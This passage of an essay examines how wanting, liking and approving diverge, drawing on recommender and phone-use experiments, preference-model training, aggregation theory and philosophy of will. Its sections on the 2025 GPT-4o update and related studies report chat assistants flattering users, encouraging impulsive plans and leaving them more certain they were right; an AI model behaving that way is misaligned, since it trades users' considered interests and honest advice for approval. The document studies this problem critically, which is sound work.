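Participants who turned down the recommendation expected to get a random article from the ten instead. Six in ten people in the ideal group therefore preferred a random article to the one the models predicted they would ideally want to read. All participants actually read the recommended article, so the ratings include those from people who had turned it down.

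Wanting and liking agreed here, and both disagreed with approving, as with the dieter and her cake. A platform that checked its click data by asking people how much they had enjoyed the articles would have become more confident in recommending the scandal. Enjoyment differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and feeling better off differed by somewhat over a third. These differences are larger than in the Twitter study, partly because Khambatta and colleagues had picked the ten articles for how much people's actual and ideal preferences differed.

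The training data suggest that people would give up little by following their ideals. Among people whose actual-preference and ideal-preference recommendations differed, the ideal-preference article scored only 4 points lower out of 100 on how much they actually wanted to read it, and 15 points higher on how much they ideally wanted to read it.

The experiment also complicates the argument that a system needs several kinds of evidence about each person. The models predicted both preferences of new users from the same two questions about each article. They could do this only because 898 other people had stated their ideals, and because saving an article for later is probably some evidence of approval, as ordering a snack a week ahead is. The predictions were rough, since the models' top pick was among a person's real top three out of ten at least 55 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per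 cent by chance.

### Limits people set on their own phones

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song asked people to act on their considered preferences as well as state them. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and which they usually could not override immediately.

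Participants received no payment for using the limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Participants' use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. This drop is a fairly direct measure of the gap between what people do and what they choose for themselves a day ahead.

Asking people to predict their use would not have revealed this gap. People without access to the limits underestimated their future use by only 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent, so their predictions were much more realistic than those of the gym members. Judging by the group with limits, many would still have preferred to reduce their use.

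Allcott and colleagues also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. These participants used the apps 56 minutes less per day during the three weeks of payments, and still 12 minutes less per day four to six weeks after the payments ended. This suggests that using the apps builds a habit that increases later use. When the researchers include habit in their model, they estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade, whereas the 22-minute figure comes directly from the experiment.

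Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report in a later summary, *Digital addiction* (2026), that cutting down did little for people's happiness. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. People may therefore have good reason to disapprove of time on their phones even if they like it about as much as whatever replaces it.

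The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and participants had responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The surveys also helped them set limits that matched their ideal use, so offering the feature alone would probably have had less effect. Short-video feeds have grown a great deal since.

Some people are dissatisfied with an app but do not want to spend less time on it. *SwitchTube* (2026) reports a field experiment comparing two ways of using YouTube, called Focus and Explore. Participants felt more satisfied and more in control with Focus, and said it fitted their goals better. They also used Focus for longer, a median of 145 minutes against 117 for Explore. Approval and time spent were both higher with Focus, so it would have been wrong to treat the longer use as a sign of compulsion.

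### Asking users to describe their feed

Platforms can also ask people what they want to see. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from viewers' answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Very few viewers answer, so the system has to learn from responses to a tiny fraction of what people watch.

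Language models let people give a general description instead. *Bonsai* (2025), for example, builds feeds from instructions in ordinary language. But Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, found that people leave out a lot when they describe a feed. Someone who asks for light-hearted humour may not think to say how much sarcasm she can tolerate.

In one experiment, 400 people described a feed they wanted for the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and what made a post useful or annoying. Others received similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the new feed to the one built from their first description, 29 per cent preferred the old one, and the rest were neutral. Those who had revised alone were split almost evenly.

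A user's first statement of what they want is therefore incomplete, even when it is honest. The comparison was between two feeds that users had described, so we can't tell from it whether they would prefer either one to a feed ranked by engagement.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants put together a feed for an imaginary person and judged it more satisfying than one that maximised engagement. However, the researchers had selected people whose statements and behaviour disagreed, and choosing for someone else is easier than resisting a tempting headline oneself.

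A larger field test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), tried five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people. According to its title, polarisation fell without a loss of engagement, so changing a feed's goal need not drive people away. But the rankings were not based on what each user said they wanted, so the test does not show what would happen if they were.

### How ratings train a chat assistant

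After a language model has learned to continue text, developers train it further to behave like an assistant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central part in this training, although developers now also use written principles and computer-generated examples.

In the usual method, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called a preference model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that

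P(A is preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the noisy-choice formula with only two options. If 75 out of 100 people prefer an answer that praises a business plan to one that points out a flaw, the praising answer gets a score about 1.1 higher. Developers then use these scores as the reward when they train the assistant by reinforcement learning.

The score does not show why people chose as they did. The 75 may have mildly enjoyed the praise while the other 25 thought the flaw would ruin the business. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) adds that a comparison does not record how strong a preference is, or whether someone is judging for themselves or for the public. A preference model trained on such comparisons combines wanting, liking and approving before anyone has measured them separately.

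Developers often add other signals, such as whether an answer is correct or safe, and the weight given to each signal can determine which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20 per cent of the reward and the main signal the rest, the frank answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If user ratings make up 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.72 to the frank answer's 0.68.

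#### What a thumbs-up measures

A user clicks thumbs-up soon after reading an answer, without being asked a specific question about it. The click probably reflects how much she liked the answer and a quick judgement of whether it was useful. It is weaker evidence of wanting, since she can be pleased with an answer and feel no urge to come back.

How well a user's rating captures approval depends on the task. A programmer can run the assistant's code and find out within a minute whether it works, so his rating may be close to his considered judgement. But someone who asks whether to leave her husband has to rate the advice long before she knows how it turns out.

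### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

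Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account only partly supports the conclusion that users liked the flattery but disapproved of it. The company considered users' feedback when it withdrew the update, but it also relied on its own judgement and its written rules, which discourage flattery. It did not report asking the people who had liked the new version whether they still approved of it a week later. No one can tell how much the ratings contributed, because the update combined several changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

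### When flattery changes the judgement

If people disapproved of flattery whenever they met it, a developer could ask for their considered opinion and correct the ratings. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed open-ended answers from 1,500 people from 75 countries. They found that 49 per cent wanted AI to be truthful, while fewer than a quarter mentioned any other single value. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, others expert opinion, and others to hear unpopular views.

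People who say they want the truth may not notice when they are being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment with hypothetical conflicts between people. Compared with participants who received other answers, those who received flattering answers rated the answers' quality 0.63 points higher and their own likelihood of returning 0.82 points higher. They also trusted the assistant more, were 2.08 points more confident that they had been in the right, and were 1.34 points less willing to repair the relationship.

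Flattery made participants rate the answer more highly and want more to come back. Asking them "Was this good advice?" might only have confirmed the high rating, because the answer had already persuaded them that they were right. To find out whether they would approve on reflection, a researcher would have to ask participants after they had heard the other person's side or seen what happened to the friendship.

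### Wanting and liking over a month

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager to form a relationship. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

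After each conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the model was, as a measure of liking. The main measure of wanting was how sad they felt each week when the conversations ended.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. But sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. People who had talked to the warm versions were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. A month with a warm version had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

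This resembles the pattern Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction, but sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting. Someone may be sad to lose a thing because she likes it, even if she feels little urge to use it. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants knew that their daily conversations were about to end. The study also required them to talk every weekday, so it could not show how often they would have come back by choice. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did, but on average the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

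Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Wanting rose while liking fell in 23 per cent of people, which is fewer than chance would predict. Wanting rose in about 68 per cent of people and liking fell in about 41 per cent, so if the two had been unrelated, about 28 per cent would have shown both changes. Liking and wanting moved in the same direction in 63 per cent of people, compared with 53 per cent expected by chance. The link was real but weak, and some of the mismatches were probably noise in the ratings.

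The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version of the model instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the model more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, there was one more such person for every 11.

These results matter for training because developers usually collect ratings in single conversations. A rating from the first day would have overstated how much more engaging people found the warm versions by the end of the month. But people rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and that comparison hardly changed over the month.

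### Conversations people rated well and sometimes regretted

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for similar problems in ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over decisions that should reflect their values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest and apparently sent its messages word for word.

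In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, and one wrote, "it wasn't me".

This is the most direct evidence from a current assistant that people can rate a conversation well and disapprove of its results, but it does not establish how often they do. The researchers could see regret only when a user came back and mentioned it, and they did not follow up with the people who gave a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to defer to an assistant and continue to approve of doing so.

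They also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for harm, so telling raters to consider honesty and harm as well as how much they like an answer may not be enough to keep the preference types apart.

### Where one source would have been enough

Actual and ideal preferences often agreed. The two kinds of model that Khambatta and colleagues trained would have recommended the same article to about half of the 898 people in the first group, even though the researchers had chosen articles that tended to divide people. For that half, a recommender based only on actual preferences would have served their ideals equally well.

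Among the phone users studied by Allcott and colleagues, 42 per cent did not want to change how much they used their phones. The researchers estimate that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Time spent is a good guide to the considered preferences of the 22 per cent and a very bad one for the 13 per cent. Someone who uses these apps for three hours a day could belong to either group, and a platform would have to ask them, or offer them limits, to find out which.

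Disagreement was concentrated in certain kinds of content. On Twitter, it appeared in political tweets but not in tweets overall. Sharma and colleagues looked for potential harm in conversations with chat assistants and found it most common in those about relationships, lifestyle and health. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A developer who asked users whether they still approved of a thousand randomly chosen conversations would probably find at most one such case, and would learn more by asking about a thousand conversations on relationships.

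## Rules for combining wanting, liking and approving

A household assistant may know that its owner enjoys cake, wants it and disapproves of eating it, but it still has to decide whether to buy any. Nandi proposed that the designer turn facial expressions, choices and ratings into three reward functions: L for liking, W for wanting and A for approving. The designer would then put these functions on one scale and combine them into a single number for each state.

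Nandi borrowed ideas for the combination from fields that already deal with conflicting preferences, such as welfare economics and constitutional law, and listed three requirements:

- *Unanimity*: if one state is better than another on liking, wanting and approving, it must be better overall.
- *A veto for approval*: a person's disapproval, or a set of values that serves as a constitution, can overrule the combined result.
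- *Limited inequality*: the three scores should stay within a certain range of each other.

Unanimity is hard to object to, but it applies only when wanting, liking and approving all agree. They conflict over the cake, so only the veto or the limit on inequality could guide that choice.

### Bob's diet

Nandi's example is Bob, who is on a diet and has a sweet tooth. Nandi gives him these scores:

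| | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees sugar and eats it | 5 | 20 | −10 |
| Sees sugar and resists | 0 | −20 | 5 |
| Never sees sugar | 0 | 0 | 5 |

One possible rule uses wanting alone, which Nandi offers as a description of how people act. Another adds up squares:

−(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)²

This measures how far a state falls short of 100 on each type. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones with the same total. A third rule uses thresholds. If any of the three scores is below −5, the state gets the lowest of them. If none is, but approval is below 0, the state gets its approval score. Otherwise it gets the average of all three.

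| | Wanting alone | Squares | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees sugar and eats it | 20 | −27,525 | −10 |
| Sees sugar and resists | −20 | −33,425 | −20 |
| Never sees sugar | 0 | −29,025 | 1.67 |

Wanting alone and the squares rule both favour eating, while the threshold rule favours never seeing sugar. The squares rule's result depends on its target of 100. Bob's scores are so small by comparison that the rule behaves almost like a plain sum, which is 15 for eating and 5 for never seeing sugar. If the target were 20, the highest score in Bob's table, eating would get −1,125 and never seeing sugar −1,025, so the assistant would hide the sugar.

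An assistant that followed the threshold rule would also hide it. But suppose a guest has already put a bowl of sweets in front of Bob, so he can only eat or resist. Bob approves of resisting and disapproves of eating, yet the rule ranks eating higher. It starts by comparing each option's lowest score of any type, which is −10 for eating and −20, from wanting, for resisting. A low enough score of any type can therefore outweigh the other two, as wanting does here.

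A rule based on approval alone would rank resisting sugar above eating it. It would also score resisting sugar the same as never seeing it, so the assistant would have no reason to spare Bob the struggle.

### Where the threshold rule fails

Nandi claims that the threshold rule meets all three requirements, but it breaks unanimity. Suppose one dinner scores −5 on liking, −5 on wanting and −1 on approving, and another scores −4, −4 and 0.5. The second dinner is better on every type. The first gets its approval score of −1, because none of its scores is below −5 and its approval is below 0. The better dinner passes both thresholds and gets the average of its scores, which is −2.5. The assistant would therefore serve the dinner that its owner likes less, wants less and approves of less. (The result is the same with −4.5 in place of −5, so it does not depend on how the rule treats a score exactly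 at the threshold.)

This fault is easy to repair by adding 4 to the average of every state that passes both thresholds. That average can't be lower than −3.33, so the addition would put every such state above all those that fail a threshold. This restores unanimity and leaves Bob's ranking unchanged, including the preference for eating over resisting.

The limit on inequality is harder to defend. The threshold rule penalises a very low score on any one type, but above the thresholds it only takes an average, so it gives 10 both to a state with scores of 30, 0 and 0 and to a state with 10 on each. The squares rule favours the balanced state. It has a smaller fault, which is that raising a score from 100 to 110 makes the total worse, but a scale that stopped at 100 would prevent this.

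A designer who limits inequality must give up at least one assumption of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies the theorem to competing interests within one person as well as to groups. The theorem assumes that each type ranks gambles by their average value, that the combination does too, and that the combination ranks two gambles equally whenever every type does. Harsanyi proved that the combination must then be a weighted sum, with the same weights in every situation.

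The squares rule is not a weighted sum, so it must break one of Harsanyi's conditions. Imagine a pudding that scores 10 on liking and 10 on wanting. The alternative is a coin toss between a pudding that scores 20 on liking and 0 on wanting and one with those scores reversed. Both options average 10 on each type, but the squares rule ranks the certain pudding higher. Someone who thinks a good pudding should be both wanted and enjoyed may find this sensible, and reject Harsanyi's conditions rather than the squares rule.

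### One scale for three attitudes

A designer who accepts a weighted sum still has to choose the weights. If Bob's approval scores counted double, the sums would be 5 for eating sugar and 10 for never seeing it, instead of 15 and 5. Nandi writes that the three functions "should be renormalized" to make them comparable, but gives no method.

The evidence may not determine a common scale for wanting, liking and approving. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out what unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a reward function. If people compared courses of action without ever making a mistake, multiplying all the rewards by ten would leave every comparison the same. Mistakes do contain information about the strength of a preference, but only for an observer who knows exactly how the difference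 in value affects how often people make them. Even then, a designer who measured Bob's wanting by how erratically he chooses and his approval by where he puts a mark on a rating scale would have no way to convert one measure into the other.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources can reduce uncertainty about a reward function if each provides information about it that the other lacks. This result applies when both sources reflect the same reward function, but Nandi's three sources are supposed to reflect three different ones.

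A common way to make scores comparable is to rescale each set to run from 0 to 1. For Bob, eating sugar then gets 1 for liking, 1 for wanting and 0 for approving, a total of 2, while never seeing sugar gets 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If the designer adds a birthday party to the list of states, with scores of 20 for liking, 20 for wanting and −10 for approving, the maximum for liking rises to 20. Eating sugar on an ordinary evening then gets only 0.25 for liking and a total of 1.25, while never seeing sugar still gets 1.5. The assistant would start hiding the sugar on ordinary evenings, even though no party is taking place.

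The threshold rule also needs a zero point. Choices reveal only differences in wanting, so an observer who added 20 to all of Bob's wanting scores would predict the same behaviour. Resisting would then score 0, 0 and 5, which passes both thresholds and averages 1.67, while eating would stay at −10. So whether the assistant encourages Bob to resist the guest's sweets would depend on an arbitrary choice of zero.

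### Arrow's theorem inside one person

The designer could try to avoid scales by using only rankings. Suppose a man with a free evening can go for a run, play the guitar or look at his phone. His running shoes are by the door and the guitar is in its case, so he feels more drawn to running than to playing.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | Run | Guitar | Phone |
| Liking | Guitar | Phone | Run |
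| Wanting | Phone | Run | Guitar |

If the majority decides, running beats the guitar, the guitar beats the phone, and the phone beats running, so no option is best. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that people who judge by several criteria can be expected to have circular preferences, which no utility function can represent.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), except in the simplest cases no rule that works from rankings alone can meet all of these conditions:

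- It can handle any set of rankings.
- It always produces an ordering, never a circle.
- It respects unanimity.
- No single ranking always decides the result.
- Its comparison of two options depends only on how each ranking orders those two.

The birthday party caused a failure of the last kind, because it reversed the order of two states that had not changed. Arrow had groups of people in mind, but *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) applies his theorem to a single person, treating their decision as a collective choice made by the influences on them.

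Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Comparisons within one person may be easier, as Bob can say whether a slice of cake was worth the guilt. But that is a judgement, so it probably comes from approving rather than from a neutral scale. Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each preference does not remove the impossibility unless the strengths can also be compared with one another.

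There are ways round the theorem, but each has a drawback. The designer could use grades, such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor", and give each state its middle grade. If eating sugar is good for liking and wanting but poor for approving, its middle grade is good. Never seeing sugar might be acceptable for liking and wanting and good for approving, so its middle grade is acceptable. This rule avoids circles, but it ranks eating sugar higher even though Bob approves more of never seeing it. It also works only if "good" means the same for a pleasure as for a judgement, which again requires a common scale.

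Majority voting produces a clear winner for some sets of options. Suppose wanting, liking and approving each have a favourite number of biscuits to eat, and each ranks other numbers lower the further they are from that favourite. If the favourite is none for approving, two for liking and six for wanting, two biscuits will beat any other number. The options for the evening with the guitar have no such natural order.

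The designer could also let one type of attitude always decide. Most people would object to letting one voter always decide an election, but the objection is weaker within one person because attitudes, unlike citizens, have no right to be heard.

### Pleasure that fades faster than disapproval

Even a plain sum on an agreed scale causes difficulties when delay reduces its terms at different rates. Suppose a slice of cake is worth 10 in pleasure and −8 in disapproval, and each day of delay halves the pleasure but takes only a tenth off the disapproval. Eating cake tonight is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Seen from tonight, eating cake tomorrow is worth 5 − 7.2 = −2.2. Bob therefore eats cake tonight and plans to have none tomorrow. Tomorrow evening the sum is 2 again, so he has another slice.

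Both types discount exponentially, so either alone would be time-consistent, but maximizing the sum of their utilities produces present bias. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that if the discount rates differ, any way of combining utility functions that respects unanimity must be time-inconsistent, unless it always follows one party. They had couples and committees in mind, but also different motives within one individual.

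The result may explain where hyperbolic discounting comes from. If a person has many equally strong motives, with daily discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward d days away keeps on average 1/(1 + d) of its value, which is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1. Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which people chose on behalf of others with different discount rates. Three quarters of the choosers showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. However, people may not combine their own motives in the same way as they combine other people's interests.

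Nandi had noted that reward functions with different discount rates cannot be merged into one unless each state's description includes time. Pitis proves a related result and illustrates it with a person who either works or plays each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Always playing is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, and always working is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2. But the calculation is the same tomorrow, so the person puts off work again each day and ends up with 1, the lowest of the three totals.

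Pitis solves this by having the system keep a record: after each day, it multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. On the second day, playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the person works. With the same adjustment, tomorrow's cake is worth −2.2 to Bob when tomorrow comes, so he refuses it as he had planned.

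The drawback is that the plan made on the first evening governs all the later ones. After ten days the weight on pleasure has fallen to about 0.001 and the weight on disapproval to 0.35, so a slice would have to be almost 300 times as pleasant before Bob should eat it. As Pitis says, people's preferences change, and they should not be stuck with an old plan forever.

He suggests letting the record fade, so that the weights drift back towards current preferences. In one example, a person gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. With a perfect record, they play once and then work for ever. With no record, they play for five days in a row and then every tenth day. If the system keeps 90 per cent of the adjusted weights at each step, they play once, work for 14 days, and then play every tenth day. Judged by the preferences of the first day, this last pattern is worth 3.105, slightly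 less than the 3.2 with a perfect record.

### Asking the person

Nandi does not think that one rule will suit every case, and suggests asking people for their *meta-preferences*, or how they would like their conflicts settled. Bob might ask the assistant to hide sweets except on birthdays. Asking would often work better than a formula, and it avoids the problem of the common scale. But Bob would probably answer when no sweets are in sight, so following his answer comes close to letting approving override wanting and liking. His answer might also vary with his mood, as the Amsterdam office workers' plans varied with their hunger.

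*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a meta-preference for inner coherence, in which a person's layers of preference support one another. It would measure coherence by how often the layers favour incompatible actions. In its example, someone works to support their family until the work harms the family, and might restore coherence by revising the goal of earning more. The measure needs other safeguards, because a system that only minimised disagreement could succeed by persuading Bob to approve of cake.

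Nandi also suggests giving more weight to whichever reward function the system measures most accurately. This confuses how accurately a reward function is measured with how much it should count. A shop's records may show very precisely what Bob buys, but that is no reason to give his wanting more weight than his judgement.

Another option is to fit the combining rule to a more complete type of preference, such as satisfaction in hindsight. On Sunday, Bob could rate his satisfaction with each evening of the week, counting both the pleasure and the regret. The designer could then choose the weights that best predicted his ratings. This would replace an arbitrary scale with one that Bob supplies. However, he has little to look back on from the evenings when he never saw any sugar, so the designer learns least about the state that the threshold rule favours. People can also be satisfied because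 something has distorted their judgement, like the users who felt more certain they were right after a chatbot had flattered them.

Asking about one state at a time can also miss what a person approves of. Perhaps Bob thinks that one dessert a week is fine and five are too many. His opinion of tonight's dessert then depends on the other six evenings, so he cannot express it as a single rating of −10. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study such priorities, which concern a whole pattern of decisions. They prove that no number of questions about individual cases would reveal the most extreme ones.

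Flanigan and Si also object to forcing people to choose. Someone asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers may be unable to decide, and someone asked to choose between an old sandwich and a plastic bag may not care. If both must pick an answer, the data will not show who was unable to decide and who didn't care. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Bob could tell the assistant that he feels conflicted about the cake, which is more informative than a reluctant yes.

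### Disagreement as a warning

A system could also wait to combine its sources when they disagree. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. The usual way to combine evidence is to multiply probabilities. If her words make it almost impossible that she prefers cake, and her choices make it almost impossible that she prefers toast, every explanation ends up with a tiny probability and the result may be meaningless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues infer that at least one method of interpreting her words or choices must be wrong, and want the system to become less certain instead.

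Adding the two reward functions would hide the conflict between them. In another of their examples, Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually booked the cheapest. The available flights take nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. With their numbers, the sum favours the five-hour flight, which neither her request nor her past bookings support. An assistant that recognised its uncertainty would ask her before booking.

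Until the assistant can ask, it should avoid steps it cannot undo. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. If Alice definitely wants either cake or toast, the assistant should make dough and stop. If both sources might be mistaken and she might want pasta, it should leave the flour alone. They compared seven ways of combining reward functions, and none had all the properties they wanted, because a method that allows for more kinds of error gives less guidance.

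However, keeping options open has a drawback for a divided person that the kitchen example leaves out. If an assistant leaves both cake and toast on the table until Bob makes up his mind, it has ruled out the outcome in which he never sees the cake. Like the woman who preferred a restaurant without cake, Bob may want the option itself removed.

### A layer of concerns

In 2026 a commenter on Nandi's post proposed that the assistant work out what each preference is about, such as health or sweetness, and then apply rules for which concern takes priority in which situation, instead of combining the three types. In Bob's case, approving has more to do with health, and liking and wanting have more to do with sweetness. On both concerns, never seeing sugar is at least as good as resisting it, and it spares him the effort, so the assistant can hide the sugar without using any thresholds.

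The conclusion is sensible, but it can be reached without appealing to concerns. In Nandi's table, never seeing sugar ties with resisting it on liking and approving, and is better on wanting. Nandi's version of unanimity doesn't apply because it requires a state to be better on all three types. A slightly stronger version, in which a state wins if it is better on one type and no worse on the others, would rank never seeing sugar above resisting it.

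Concerns could help more with the choice between eating sugar and never seeing it, where the types of preference conflict. A rule such as "long-term aims come before immediate satisfaction" might carry over from Bob's diet to someone who wants to learn a language but never opens the textbook, whereas scores for particular states would have to be collected again. But without exceptions, the rule would forbid cake even on birthdays. Someone still has to decide how to trade health against sweetness, and the assistant would have to learn the answer from the same facial expressions, choices and statements.

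## Which preference should count

Any rule for combining wanting, liking and approving has to give each of them some weight, and we can't learn what the weights should be from a person's facial expressions, choices or words. Choosing the weights is a question of values, and philosophers disagree about the answer. Their positions are easier to compare when applied to a single case.

On Sunday afternoon, Ruth tells her household assistant not to order takeaway for her after 10 p.m., even if she asks. At midnight on Wednesday, she asks it to order noodles. She wants them and would enjoy them, and nobody else would be worse off. The assistant has to place the order or refuse.

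### The desires a person wants to have

One argument for following Sunday's instruction starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Frankfurt called these second-order desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A man might want to crave heroin, just to know what the craving feels like, without wanting it to move him to act. When someone does want a particular desire to move him to act, Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*.

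Frankfurt describes three addicts with the same physical addiction, all of whom give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries everything he can think of to resist. The willing addict is delighted with his and would try to renew it if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel torn and may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he has no view about which of his desires he should act on.

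These men's dose records might look the same. But the unwilling addict has sided with his wish to abstain, which Frankfurt says makes that wish "more truly his own" than the craving. Frankfurt was writing about free will, not about how to help people, but his idea extends naturally to helping. If helping someone means adopting his aims, a helper should not adopt one he has disowned. Ruth's instruction looks like a second-order volition, since she doesn't want her midnight appetite to determine what she eats. On this view, the assistant should refuse.

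The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are only more desires, so it is unclear why they should have special authority. Someone could be as indifferent to conflicts among these volitions as the wanton is to conflicts among his cravings. Frankfurt had already argued that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every higher level. Watson considered this arbitrary because it rules out questions about the next level without answering them.

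Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from *valuing* it, which means judging it to be good or worth doing. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any good in doing so, and a formula that gave these urges even a small positive weight would misrepresent both people. Ruth's desire is milder, since she presumably thinks noodles are a good thing at seven in the evening.

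Watson takes a person's values to be the aims and principles that she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good life. He thinks people usually ask what is worth doing rather than which of their desires they want to be moved by. On Sunday, for example, Ruth was probably thinking about her sleep or her bank balance. Her values must still have some influence on her conduct. If she never felt any inclination to keep to her rule, that would be evidence that she doesn't value it.

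An assistant can serve someone's values without suppressing her appetites. Watson points out that much of the value of eating depends on hunger, and that most people would feel a loss if their hunger disappeared and tasteless capsules kept them alive. An assistant that followed Ruth's values would refuse the noodles at midnight but might suggest them for Thursday's dinner.

### How anyone acts against her own judgement

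The argument so far assumes that Ruth can judge the noodles to be a mistake and freely order them anyway. Socrates denied that this is possible, and in 1952 the moral philosopher R. M. Hare defended a similar view. He argued that sincerely judging that one ought to do something includes telling oneself to do it, and that anyone who sincerely accepts such a command obeys it if she can. On this view, either Ruth cannot help ordering the noodles, or she means only that other people would call them a mistake. If Hare were right, free choices would always reveal what people approve of, and a model based on choices would miss much less.

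*Weakness of Will* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) replies with an example from J. L. Austin. A man at a college dinner takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each guest. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch or gobble. Austin wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

In 1970, Donald Davidson tried to allow for such cases while keeping a close link between judgement and action. He accepted that someone who judges one action better than another wants to do it more. He also accepted that if she wants to do it more and believes she is free to do either, she will do it if she intentionally does either. Together, these principles seem to rule out Ruth's order.

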